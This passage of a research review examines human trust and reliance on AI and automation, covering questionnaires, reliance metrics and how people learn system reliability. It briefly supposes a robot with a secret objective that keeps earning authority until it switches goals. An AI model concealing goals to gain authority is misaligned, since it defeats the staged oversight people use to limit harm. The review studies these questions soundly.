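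Devitt argues that people should sometimes distrust even a system that is more competent than they are. In Devitt's view, soldiers should not trust an AI commander that orders them to a place where, as far as they can tell, they would put civilians at needless risk, even if it makes better decisions than human commanders. This makes sense when winning battles and giving lawful orders are treated as separate contracts, because a record of winning battles is poor evidence that an order is lawful. The soldiers' refusal would be harder to defend if the system also had a long record of orders that looked wrong at the time but turned out to be lawful and to save lives.

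### Trusting and relying

Many philosophers would reject the second step because they think someone can be perfectly reliable without being trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. They can rely on him to treat them well, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why.

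Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something else. According to Richard Holton, to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will, even if one has doubts. Annette Baier argued that people feel disappointed when something they merely rely on, such as an alarm clock, fails, but can feel betrayed by someone they trust.

Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Baier held that to trust someone is to count on their goodwill. Critics reply that people often trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster counts on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Others propose that trust means counting on the other person's interest in keeping up the relationship, or on their moral integrity.

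If trustworthiness requires goodwill, a drone can't be trustworthy and its owner can only rely on it. Jacovi and colleagues instead call it trust if the user attributes intentions to the machine and reliance if not, so one person may trust a chatbot while another only relies on it. Devitt doubts that the traditional distinction between trust and reliance suits autonomous systems, and suggests starting from a model in management research that divides trust into competence and integrity. People might then expect integrity from the engineers and companies rather than from the machine.

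Devitt's suggestion seems the most useful. People who bought the robot that switched objectives in 2025 would have good reason to feel betrayed by its programmers, rather than by the robot. If the tarpaulin drone's flaw was an honest mistake, its owner has reason only to be disappointed. This difference should affect what each of them does next. Devitt cites research suggesting that one failure of integrity can destroy trust in a way that one failure of competence doesn't. That reaction is sensible, because a company that lied about one product may also have lied about its other products and its test results.

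Matching trust to reliability is in one respect easier to defend for machines than for people, because trusting a machine, such as a drone, doesn't make it perform better. By contrast, parents sometimes lend a teenager the car even though they think he may well abuse their trust, because they hope that being trusted will make him more responsible.

### Evidence for particular people

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, disputes the third step. Tate, who works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government on security, thinks the word "trust" covers too many different needs. Officials say that testing should build trust in a military system, but the commander needs enough evidence to authorise its use, the operator needs to know when to rely on it, and Congress needs a reason to pay for it.

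Tate's alternative is the assurance case, which engineers already use in safety and cybersecurity. It is a set of explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. For the drone, it might include the following:

| Who needs convincing | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulator | The drone lands safely if a motor fails | Flights with one motor switched off |
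| Insurer | It finds at least 95% of holes in dry weather | A trial on roofs that inspectors also checked by hand |
| Inspector on site | Its rain warning appears before the pictures become unusable | Trials in which inspectors used it in the rain |

None of these claims covers finding holes when it is raining, so an insurer who wanted to use the drone in wet weather would have to ask for more evidence.

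Evidence that convinces one person may be useless to another. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate observes that this was irrelevant to regulators but might reassure the public. The passenger list is somewhat better evidence than a logo, since it suggests that people close to the facts believed the aircraft was safe, but they could have been wrong.

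Tate's definition of trustworthiness also covers how people use the system. A trustworthy system does its job well, does nothing undesirable, and works in a way that its intended users will consistently use it correctly. A self-driving car that needs its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom fails the last requirement, however good its software is. Early software for reading mammograms helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection.

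Including users in this way creates a problem for matching trust to trustworthiness. Suppose a self-driving car makes a dangerous mistake on 10 trips in 1,000, and an attentive driver catches nine of them. Together they are safe on 99.9% of trips. If the driver learns that figure and decides she can stop watching the road, the safety rate falls to 99%, and the trust that was accurate while she watched is now too high.

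Assurance cases are better than general appeals to trust for deciding whether people may use a system, but an operator can't use them to decide whether to believe the system at a particular moment. Tate accepts that operators still need to rely on systems appropriately, and that this depends on training, familiarity and interface design as well as testing. Lee and See argue that trust guides people in situations that no procedure covers. Even if the Royal Majesty's receiver had come with an excellent assurance case for normal satellite reception, the second officer would still have had to choose between the display and the lookouts when they reported blue and white water ahead.

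### Authority that grows with the record

MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests restricting what a new system may do, so that its failures cause little harm, and relaxing the restrictions as people gain confidence in it. (MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.) Aviation regulators already do this with twin-engine aircraft, allowing airlines to fly them further from airports where they could land in an emergency as confidence in the engine's reliability grows.

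Such authority should grow slowly. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 300 jobs without a mistake to be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 1 in 100, about 3,000 for 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

This approach would protect the owner who likes the logo, because the drone wouldn't earn any authority for its logo. It works best when more authority makes failures more harmful but no more likely. An engine, for example, runs much the same whether the nearest airport is one hour away or three. But an AI assistant that moves from drafting emails to making payments has a new task, and its record with emails is weak evidence of how it will handle money. The approach wouldn't protect against the robot with the secret objective, which would have kept earning authority until the day it switched.

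MITRE doesn't treat staged authority as a substitute for trust. It argues that people's confidence often depends on whether a system does the right thing "for the right reasons", so operators need to understand why it acts as it does. Restrictions limit the damage when users misjudge a system, but users still have to judge it within those limits.

### Could people do without trust?

People often rely on systems they don't trust. Devitt gives the example of apps whose users know the company may sell their data but find the service too useful to give up. Devitt suggests it may be better to treat reliance as a measure of people's risk aversion, with trustworthiness as a significant part of it.

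Thinking about risk means considering how bad a failure would be. A robot that drops one in ten of the peppers it picks may be good enough for a farm, but nobody should use it to lift children out of a boat. Weighing a risk also requires estimating how likely the system is to fail. That estimate can be too high, too low, or right by luck, so the problems with trust remain even if people talk about risk instead.

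In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) question whether researchers should focus on trust when studying decisions made with AI. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The tool was right and she trusted it, but that doesn't settle whether she made a good decision.

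In their account, choosing a path is the lowest of three levels of decision. The next level is choosing how to decide, since the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. The highest level is working out what she wants and what her options are. Following the tool is one way to decide, and calibration concerns only whether the tool is worth following.

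Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which people can list all the possible outcomes. In large-world problems they can't, and they may work out what they want only while deciding. The AI can also change what they want. A hiker whose AI tool always ranks routes by length, for example, may start to care more about length than about shelter. Researchers then have no fixed standard for judging whether she trusted the tool the right amount.

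The hiker's accident is consistent with the usual account of appropriate trust. The tool was reliable at finding the shortest path, but if she took its advice as a sign that the path was safe, she trusted it with the wrong task. Lee and See already count this as a fault in trust, a failure of functional specificity. She may also have made a sensible choice and been unlucky.

The point about large-world problems is stronger, since it is hard to see how anyone could calculate the reliability of advice on, say, whether to change careers. But Benk and Sokol offer arguments rather than experiments, and they say that trust still matters. They argue that researchers apply calibration to problems it doesn't suit, a milder claim than their title suggests.

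They would like AI tools to help people work out their goals and options as well as choose between them. Such a tool might have advised the hiker to turn back, but she would still have had to decide whether to believe it as the storm approached.

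## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

To find out whether the hiker trusted her tool the right amount, a researcher would need one number for her trust and another for the tool's reliability. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliability by testing the system. The difference between the two numbers is meaningful only if both are on the same scale.

Converting a trust questionnaire score to a fraction doesn't make it comparable to an AI's reliability. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK a trust questionnaire about an AI that looks for skin cancer. (XAI is explainable AI, which shows users something of how it reached an answer.) Answers ran from 1 to 5, and the average after people had used the AI was 3.89. That average becomes 0.72 if the lowest answer counts as 0 and the highest as 1, but 0.78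 if it is divided by 5. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, the first figure would indicate undertrust and the second overtrust, even though both come from the same answers. Neither figure is the share of cases in which these people expected the AI to be right.

### The main questionnaires

AI researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative. Some researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements and average all 12 into one trust score, as Jian and colleagues' findings implied they could. Others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust.

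In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested which method fits people's answers. They showed 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The system worked well in one video and failed in the other, where the chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown, or the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The questionnaire easily separated good systems from bad ones, with average trust scores of 4.57 and 2.00 for the chatbots and 4.10 and 2.06 for the cars.

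However, a single score fitted the answers poorly. Its misfit on one standard measure was 0.157, while a good model's is below 0.06. Separate scores for trust and distrust reduced the misfit to 0.103, which is still too high, but they passed two other tests that the single score failed. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately.

This is evidence against treating trust and distrust as two ends of one line. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found −0.95 or stronger. But people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which can make a questionnaire that measures one thing appear to measure two. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could explain their result. Researchers who want a single measure of trust can use only the seven positive statements.

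The scores also show why they should not be read as probabilities. The good chatbot made no mistakes in its video, yet its score of 4.57 converts to only 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that were a probability, people would have undertrusted the chatbot by 40 percentage points. More likely, they were sensibly cautious after seeing a few easy questions, or they rarely choose "extremely" for anything.

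Two newer questionnaires are broader. The Trust in AI Scale has 30 items in six groups, including the system's ability, integrity and transparency. Hoffman and colleagues' Trust Scale for the AI Context is a different questionnaire. The Trust Of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, produces one score for how well people think a system performs and another for how well they think they understand it. The second score could help identify people who trust a system without knowing how it works, but only if they judge their own understanding accurately. Ventura and colleagues' participants rated their understanding at 5.65 out of 7 before the main task, although most had little or no experience of such systems.

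*How Much Trust is Enough?* sets cut-offs on the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a nine-item questionnaire. An average of 2.30 or less out of 5 counts as undertrust, 3.61 or more counts as overtrust, and anything in between is adequate. The cut-offs come from surveys of 711 people who watched a video about police facial recognition and 227 who watched one about paying by face. After answering the questionnaire, they chose a description of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers took the two extremes as signs of undertrust and overtrust, and worked out which scores went with them.

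The researchers never measured how accurate either system was, so their ranges can show that a person's trust is unusually high or low, but not that it is wrong. Someone who scores 4 is classed as overtrusting even if the system is flawless, and someone who scores 3 is classed as having adequate trust even if it is useless. The questionnaire also covers legal protection, so a good new privacy law could move a user from "adequate" to "overtrust" even if the technology stayed the same. The researchers offer the ranges as a first guide that users of the scale should interpret in context.

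### Asking for a probability

The simplest way to put trust and reliability on one scale is to ask people how likely the system is to be right. If person i gives a probability tᵢ and the system is right in a share r of tests, the signed gap is

gapᵢ = tᵢ − r

As before, a positive gap is overtrust. If people give a separate probability for each output, researchers can also calculate a Brier score.

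Averaging the signed gap over a group can hide every error in it. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. Five users expect 95% and five expect 65%, so their average is exactly 80% and their average gap is zero, though all ten are wrong by 15 points. Taking the size of each gap and ignoring its sign avoids the problem:

average error = (1/n) Σ |tᵢ − r|

This gives 0.15 for the ten users, but it doesn't show whether they trust the system too much or too little. A researcher should also report how many people are above the line and how many are below it. An airline that saw only the zero would cancel its training. One that saw only the 0.15 might warn all ten pilots about overtrust, which would make the five who already trust too little even less calibrated.

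Ventura and colleagues showed participants 15 of an AI's predictions about skin lesions. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The average ratings were 70, 70 and 72, and the correlations between the three sets of ratings were 0.87 to 0.93. People seem to treat a trust slider marked in percentages as a question about accuracy. The slider is therefore suitable for calculating the gap between trust and accuracy, but it probably doesn't measure anything else that trust involves.

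The researchers compared the answers with six benchmarks, including accuracy, precision (the share of the AI's cancer warnings that were correct) and recall (the share of actual cancers that it caught). Average trust was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy people had experienced but differed from the other five benchmarks, so whether their trust counts as calibrated depends on the benchmark. Ventura and colleagues warn that even the match with accuracy may be a coincidence. The match also holds only for the average. The standard deviation of people's trust was 13 points, so roughly a third of them probably averaged below 57 or above 83.

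Researchers should choose the benchmark before they see the answers, and it should fit the decision people face. A patient deciding whether to skip a doctor's appointment after an AI mole check gives the all-clear needs to know how many cancers the AI misses. Its overall accuracy could be high simply because most moles are harmless.

### Counting what people accept and reject

Researchers can also watch what people do with a system's output. This measures reliance instead of trust, and it requires two figures:

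share of right outputs accepted = right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs

share of wrong outputs rejected = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs

Suppose a machine produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. Anna accepts 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 78 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Carla accepts everything.

| | Outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Good decisions |
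|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 80 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 |
| **Ben** | 80 | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 96 |
| **Carla** | 100 | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 |

Anna and Ben both accept 80% of the outputs, which equals the machine's reliability. But Anna accepts 80% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, so she does no better than if she chose at random. She makes 12 fewer good decisions than Carla, who doesn't check anything. A researcher who compared only acceptance rate with reliability would still call both Anna and Ben perfectly calibrated. A person who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones should accept all of them or none, depending on how well she would do alone, so Anna is wrong to accept 80%.

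*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones separately. Anna's 80% does not distinguish between the two. She and Ben have the same reliance, so the whole difference between their results comes from their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

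Measurement can go wrong just as easily when people hand over part of a task. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed a game to compare trust, reliance and capability on scales from 0 to 100%. A player sorts shapes on a conveyor belt and decides what share to give to a robot called Otto, which sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes it receives. The belt speed is set so that the player alone would sort 80%. Goroza and colleagues published the design before they had results, but arithmetic already shows a difficulty in interpreting them.

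Suppose the player has time to sort only 80 of every 100 shapes and misses none of those. Otto sorts 80% of what it gets. If she matches her reliance to its capability and gives it 80 shapes, it sorts 64 and she sorts the other 20, for a total of 84. If she gives it only 20, it sorts 16 and she sorts 80, for a total of 96. Giving Otto 20 shapes is best here, and it is still best when Otto can sort only half or a fifth of what it gets. The right amount of reliance depends on what she can do herself, so it needn't equal the machine's capability or even rise with it.

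### Did the advice change anything?

Ben's figures don't show that he used the machine well, even though they look excellent. Suppose each question has two possible answers and Ben decided on his before seeing the machine's. He could have ignored the machine and been right 96 times in 100 on his own. He would still have "accepted" 78 right outputs, because they matched the answers he had already chosen.

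To rule this out, researchers ask people for an answer, show them the machine's, and let them change their minds. They can then calculate two measures that leave out the cases where person and machine agreed from the start:

relative AI reliance = switches to the machine's right answer ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the machine was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person began right and the machine was wrong

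If Ben ignored the machine, his relative AI reliance is 0 out of 2 and his relative self-reliance is 18 out of 18. Suppose instead that he began with the wrong answer on 22 of the machine's right outputs and switched to the machine's answer on 20 of them. His row in the table would be the same, but his relative AI reliance would be 91%, and he would have avoided 20 errors by switching.

Readers can misjudge an over-reliance rate if they don't check what it is divided by. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as the number of right answers that people abandoned for wrong advice, divided by all the cases in which they first disagreed with the machine. Suppose a woman disagrees with a machine 30 times, and in five of those cases she is right and the machine is wrong. If she gives in all five times, her over-reliance is 5 out of 30, or 17%. But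 her relative self-reliance, the share of those five cases in which she kept her right answer, is zero.

When the answer is a quantity, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the machine's figure. This is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A driver thinks a journey will take 40 minutes, her satnav predicts 60, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 20 minutes between her first estimate and the satnav's, so her weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the satnav and 1 if she adopted its figure. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 2 for this driver and would be undefined for one who ignored the advice.) The measure doesn't work if the advice equals the first estimate, because the fraction then divides by zero.

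A weight of 0.5 is neither good nor bad in itself. If both the driver and the satnav are right on average and their errors are independent, the weight that makes her final estimate most accurate is

best weight = (her typical error)² ÷ [(her typical error)² + (the satnav's typical error)²]

If a driver's estimate and her satnav's are equally accurate, she should move halfway towards the satnav's. If her typical error is 10 minutes and the satnav's is 5, the best weight for the satnav's estimate is 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 0.8, so moving only halfway gives it too little influence. Without figures for both errors, the weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced people, but not whether they were right to accept it.

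### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis looked for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior. They began with 729 search results and kept 22 studies, most published between 2023 and 2025.

| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
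| Under-reliance | 8 |
| How often people agree with the AI | 8 |
| How often people switch to the AI's answer | 8 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

The most common measure, the accuracy of people's decisions, can't distinguish good use of a machine from blind acceptance. Someone who accepts all the advice of a machine that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time. Rates of agreement and switching have the same weakness. More of the studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance, so a method that makes people reject more advice, good and bad, could easily look like a success.

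The field has improved in that 20 of the 22 studies asked people to decide before they saw the advice. But 20 also relied on laypeople or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, likewise conclude from a separate review that researchers have largely neglected realistic decisions. An online worker who accepts a wrong answer about a stranger's loan loses little, so these experiments may be better evidence of how people save effort than of how bank staff would behave.

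Studies of trust often use the same measures as studies of reliance. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. This matters because the two do not always change together.

### When ratings and actions differ

People's ratings of a system's reliability and their reliance on it usually move together, but not always. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot that argued for one of two answers. For 37 of the students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. They later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them ended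 up agreeing with it in the fifth conversation.

Part of the gap between opinion and behaviour may come from the study's design. The fifth question was the one each student had felt least sure about, so rejecting the chatbot meant falling back on something close to a guess. The chatbot could also have made a good argument on that question despite its poor record. The students rated the chatbot only after learning the fifth answer, so some may have thought better of it when they agreed with it. With so few students, the true figure could be from about 45% to 75%. Still, most students agreed with the chatbot even though its being wrong on all four earlier questions was a reason to choose the other answer.

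In a second experiment, nobody told the students which answers were correct. They still noticed that the always-right chatbot made fewer false claims than the others, but this didn't affect how often they followed it. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that ratings mostly agreed with behaviour, and when they differed, ratings were usually the better guide to the chatbot's quality. A researcher would have needed both measures to see that these students noticed the difference in accuracy but that noticing it protected them less than their ratings suggested.

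Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they relied heavily on AI even though they doubted its competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. Making tutors easier to approach might help these students more than teaching them that AI makes mistakes, which they already know.

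Pooling people from different groups can even reverse the relationship between trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked factual claims with help from an AI that gave different kinds of explanation, or none. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also agreed with it more (r = 0.43). But within each of the three groups compared, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.35 and −0.17, the last not statistically significant). This can happen if the groups with higher average trust also have higher average agreement, while the more trusting people within each group agree slightly less. The pooled correlation is therefore poor evidence that a more trusting person will rely on the AI more.

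One participant's comment, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", suggests a reason for the negative figures. If the AI was usually right, people who checked would often have ended up agreeing with it. Agreement looks the same in the data whether or not people checked first, so researchers who want to tell the two cases apart need to record whether people opened the evidence.

### Reliability is an estimate too

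A machine's reliability, like the drone's in rain, is estimated from a limited number of cases, though this report has so far treated it as known. If a machine is right on 80 of 100 test cases, its true reliability in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. If one user expects 75% and another expects 85%, the test gives a researcher no grounds for telling either of them that they are wrong.

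Testing more cases narrows the range, but it doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. Ventura and colleagues divided their skin-lesion images into five sets of 15 and gave each person one set. They made sure every set included awkward cases, such as a confident but wrong prediction, so the accuracy a person experienced differed from the AI's overall accuracy. Both are reasonable benchmarks, but experienced accuracy is fairer for judging how well people learn from what they see. To predict whether people will use the AI well next month, a researcher needs its accuracy on the patients they will see then, which nobody has measured yet.

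Some tasks have no single right answer, but Raees and Papangelis note that most measures of reliance assume a person either accepts or rejects an answer that is right or wrong. A letter drafted by a chatbot may suit one sender but embarrass another, and most people would edit it before sending. Researchers can still measure reliability here, but they first have to decide what counts as a good letter, and a user may look miscalibrated only because her standards differ from theirs.

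Even a reliability of exactly zero can be the wrong benchmark for trust. The chatbot misled students in Jones and colleagues' study because the researchers had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. Without those instructions, it could answer the questions correctly. A student who believed it in the first conversation trusted that chatbot too much, but her trust may have been about right for the chatbot she used at home.

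## Learning a system's limits by using it

People can discover quickly that a system is bad, but they need a lot of experience to establish that it is very good. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment had strong evidence that their chatbot was unreliable after four wrong answers, because a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would be wrong four times in a row only about once in 600 tries. They would have learned much less from four right answers, because such a chatbot would be right four times in a row in 41% of tries, and one that is right 99% of the time would be in 96%.

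### What experience can teach at best

Suppose a system fails in a fraction q of its uses, and one use has no bearing on the next. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a user needs a run of successes so long that a system with a 1% failure rate would produce it at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

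She therefore needs 299 uses without a failure. If the system fails once along the way, she needs 473 uses in all. Even a system that fails in 0.5% of uses, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 uses without a failure.

Those uses also have to occur in the conditions the user wants to learn about. If a driver wants to know how well her car's automation handles snow, and it snows on 2% of her trips, she needs about 299 ÷ 0.02 = 14,950 trips. At five trips a day, that would take about eight years. Even the weaker conclusion that the car fails on fewer than one snowy trip in ten takes 29 successes in snow, or about 1,450 trips.

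A driver who has read the results of a good trial can learn a system's limits in fewer trips. But ordinary use can't be relied on to reveal a rare weakness in a rare condition before the weakness causes harm.

### People who stop using a system stop learning about it

The calculation assumes that the user keeps using the system and always finds out whether it worked. Suppose 1,000 people try a tool that is right 80% of the time, and stop using it if it makes two or more errors in the first five uses. About 263 of them will stop, having seen it get 55% right on average. The other 737 will have seen it get 89% right on average, which is too high, but their estimates will settle near 80% as they continue.

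The 263 people who gave up have no reason to change their minds. The average estimate across all 1,000 therefore ends at about 73%, seven points too low, even though each person's estimate matched what they had seen. If the developers then improve the tool until it is right 95% of the time, only the 737 who still use it will find out. A company that surveys only its current users will miss this undertrust.

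Errors that nobody notices have the opposite effect. If a system has reliability r and its user notices a fraction v of its errors, it appears to be right this often:

apparent reliability = 1 − v(1 − r)

If a tool is right 80% of the time but its user notices only one in four of its errors, she will think it is right 95% of the time. More practice won't correct her estimate, because it already fits everything she has seen.

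*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) gives an example of people learning little about a system's errors. Sixty students played a mining game in which they operated a drill on one screen and occasionally switched to another to see whether a cart was ready. An alarm was meant to sound when the cart was ready. For some students, it caught 91% of ready carts but also sounded on 15% of the occasions when the cart wasn't ready. For others, the figures were 67% and 3%.

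The students answered about 97% of alarms whichever version of the alarm they had. Without being prompted, those whose alarm missed a third of the carts didn't look at the cart noticeably more often than those whose alarm missed a tenth. Nobody told them when the alarm had missed a cart, so they had little chance to learn about this kind of error.

Their indifference to false alarms was probably sensible. The drill earned three minerals a second and a ready cart earned 100. If looking took two seconds, it was worthwhile even when only one alarm in 15 was genuine. Because a false alarm lost them so little, the students' behaviour doesn't show whether they had noticed the false alarms.

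### How people update their estimates

When people see whether an automated system was right each time, their estimates of its reliability generally move in the right direction, but slowly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, with 240 students. The students identified ships on a map with an automated aid, learned after each ship whether the aid had been right, and estimated the probability that it would be right about the next one. The aid's reliability changed without warning in most conditions, and in two of them it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. On average, the students' estimates lagged behind the aid's true reliability and never fully caught up with it. The most recent result had a large effect on their estimates.

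Strickland and colleagues compared several mathematical descriptions of this learning. A simple one is the delta rule, which moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The description that fitted best, in seven of the eight conditions, combines a slow learner and a fast one. The person normally gives the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. In one condition the average slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. With those figures, a person who starts at 90% would respond as follows:

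| Event | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Aid is wrong | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Aid is wrong again | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Aid is right | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Her estimate barely moves after one error, collapses after the second, and returns almost to where it was after a single success.

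The slow learner also gives old results less and less weight. With a learning rate of 0.03, her estimate is about as precise as a plain average of the last 66 uses, however many years she has used the aid. That is far fewer than the 299 uses needed to confirm a failure rate below 1%. But discounting old results helps her adapt when the system's reliability changes suddenly. Her estimate moves halfway to the new reliability in about 23 uses, whereas a person who gave equal weight to 1,000 earlier uses would need another 1,000.

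People varied widely around these averages. Strickland and colleagues could identify a clear best description for 83% of the students. Of these, 7% to 47%, depending on the condition, seemed not to update their estimates at all. In the condition with the 47% figure, the researchers told students at the outset that the aid was 90% reliable, and its reliability then dropped to 70% for a quarter of the experiment before recovering. A student who kept estimating 90% was right most of the time, so failing to update was a smaller mistake there than it sounds.

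### When reliability rises and trust doesn't

The ship experiments asked people for a probability, while experiments that ask people how much they trust an aid have produced stranger results. In 2024, Rittenberg and colleagues published two experiments in which people judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid, over 300 trials. In the first, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Trust fell in both groups, even though the second group's aid was improving. In the second experiment, a group whose aid improved from 70% to 100% did come to trust it more. An aid that is right 50% of the time on a question with two answers is no better than guessing, and people who started with one apparently found it hard to change their opinion of it.

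The participants also had little to go on, because nobody told them which answers were correct. They could only notice how often the aid agreed with them. If a person is right with probability h and the aid with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

hp + (1 − h)(1 − p)

A person who is right 70% of the time agrees with a useless aid 50% of the time and with a perfect one 70% of the time. For a person who is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 90%. More skilled people can therefore judge the aid's reliability more easily from how often they agree with it. This may explain why, in the study by Rittenberg and colleagues, people who were more confident in their own ability adjusted their trust more as reliability changed, though confidence isn't the same as skill. Weak evidence could explain why trust rose too little in the improving group,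 but not why it fell. Perhaps those people started with high expectations and gradually gave them up.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the first experiment with 80 people recruited online, and had them answer before they saw the aid's advice. This time trust stayed roughly flat in both groups, but the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer followed its reliability, rising by about two percentage points per block of 50 trials in one group and falling by about three in the other. The two trends differed significantly, but neither was significant by itself, so the change in behaviour was small.

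People's final accuracy followed the aid's reliability much more closely, but that isn't good evidence that they adjusted to it. If a person switches in a fixed share s of disagreements, whether or not the aid is right, her final accuracy is

h + s(p − h)

Consider a person who follows an aid's advice in 40% of cases and decides the rest herself, getting 70% of those right. Her overall accuracy rises from 62% to 82% as the aid's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, even though her behaviour hasn't changed.

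In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested whether a lack of feedback explained the flat trust by running another version in which 80 people learned the right answer after every trial. Trust still didn't follow reliability. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, with no sign that the difference shrank, even though by the end their aid was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect.

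There are reasons to doubt that this holds generally, though it would be alarming if it did. The reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated several blocks from one person as if they came from different people, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. Both experiments used online workers, and in the first, Holland and colleagues excluded 59 of 139 people, most likely for not paying attention. Hutchinson's students also saw every result, and their estimates did change. The students answered a question about the aid's next answer, while the online workers rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated system", so some of the workers may have been expressing a general attitude rather than a forecast.

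First impressions have appeared to matter in longer studies too. When people searched for housing over several sessions with an automated adviser, their trust developed slowly and their early impressions of the adviser were highly influential. A user's first few encounters are a small sample, so two people with the same system can form quite different opinions of it by chance.

### What a failure does to trust

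Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) found that a system's failures affect trust more than its successes do. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (2021) describes the same pattern in people who worked with a robot on a series of batteries. Trust rose gradually when the robot was always reliable and fell in larger steps when it was always unreliable.

When people's trust in a reliable system falls more after a failure than it rises after a success, some of the difference follows from ordinary learning rather than a bias against machines. Under the delta rule, with learning rate α, a person who expects a system to be right 95% of the time lowers her estimate by 0.95α after a failure and raises it by 0.05α after a success. The failure changes her estimate 19 times as much because it surprises her more. To show that people overreact to failures, researchers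 would have to find a larger difference than the delta rule predicts.

Trust can recover quickly if people carry on using the system. Researchers at Ulm University had 31 people sit in a driving simulator and play Tetris while the car drove itself along a motorway. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway through the drive, slowed down and stopped safely at the side of the road. Everyone rated their trust after each overtaking manoeuvre, on a scale from 1 to 7:

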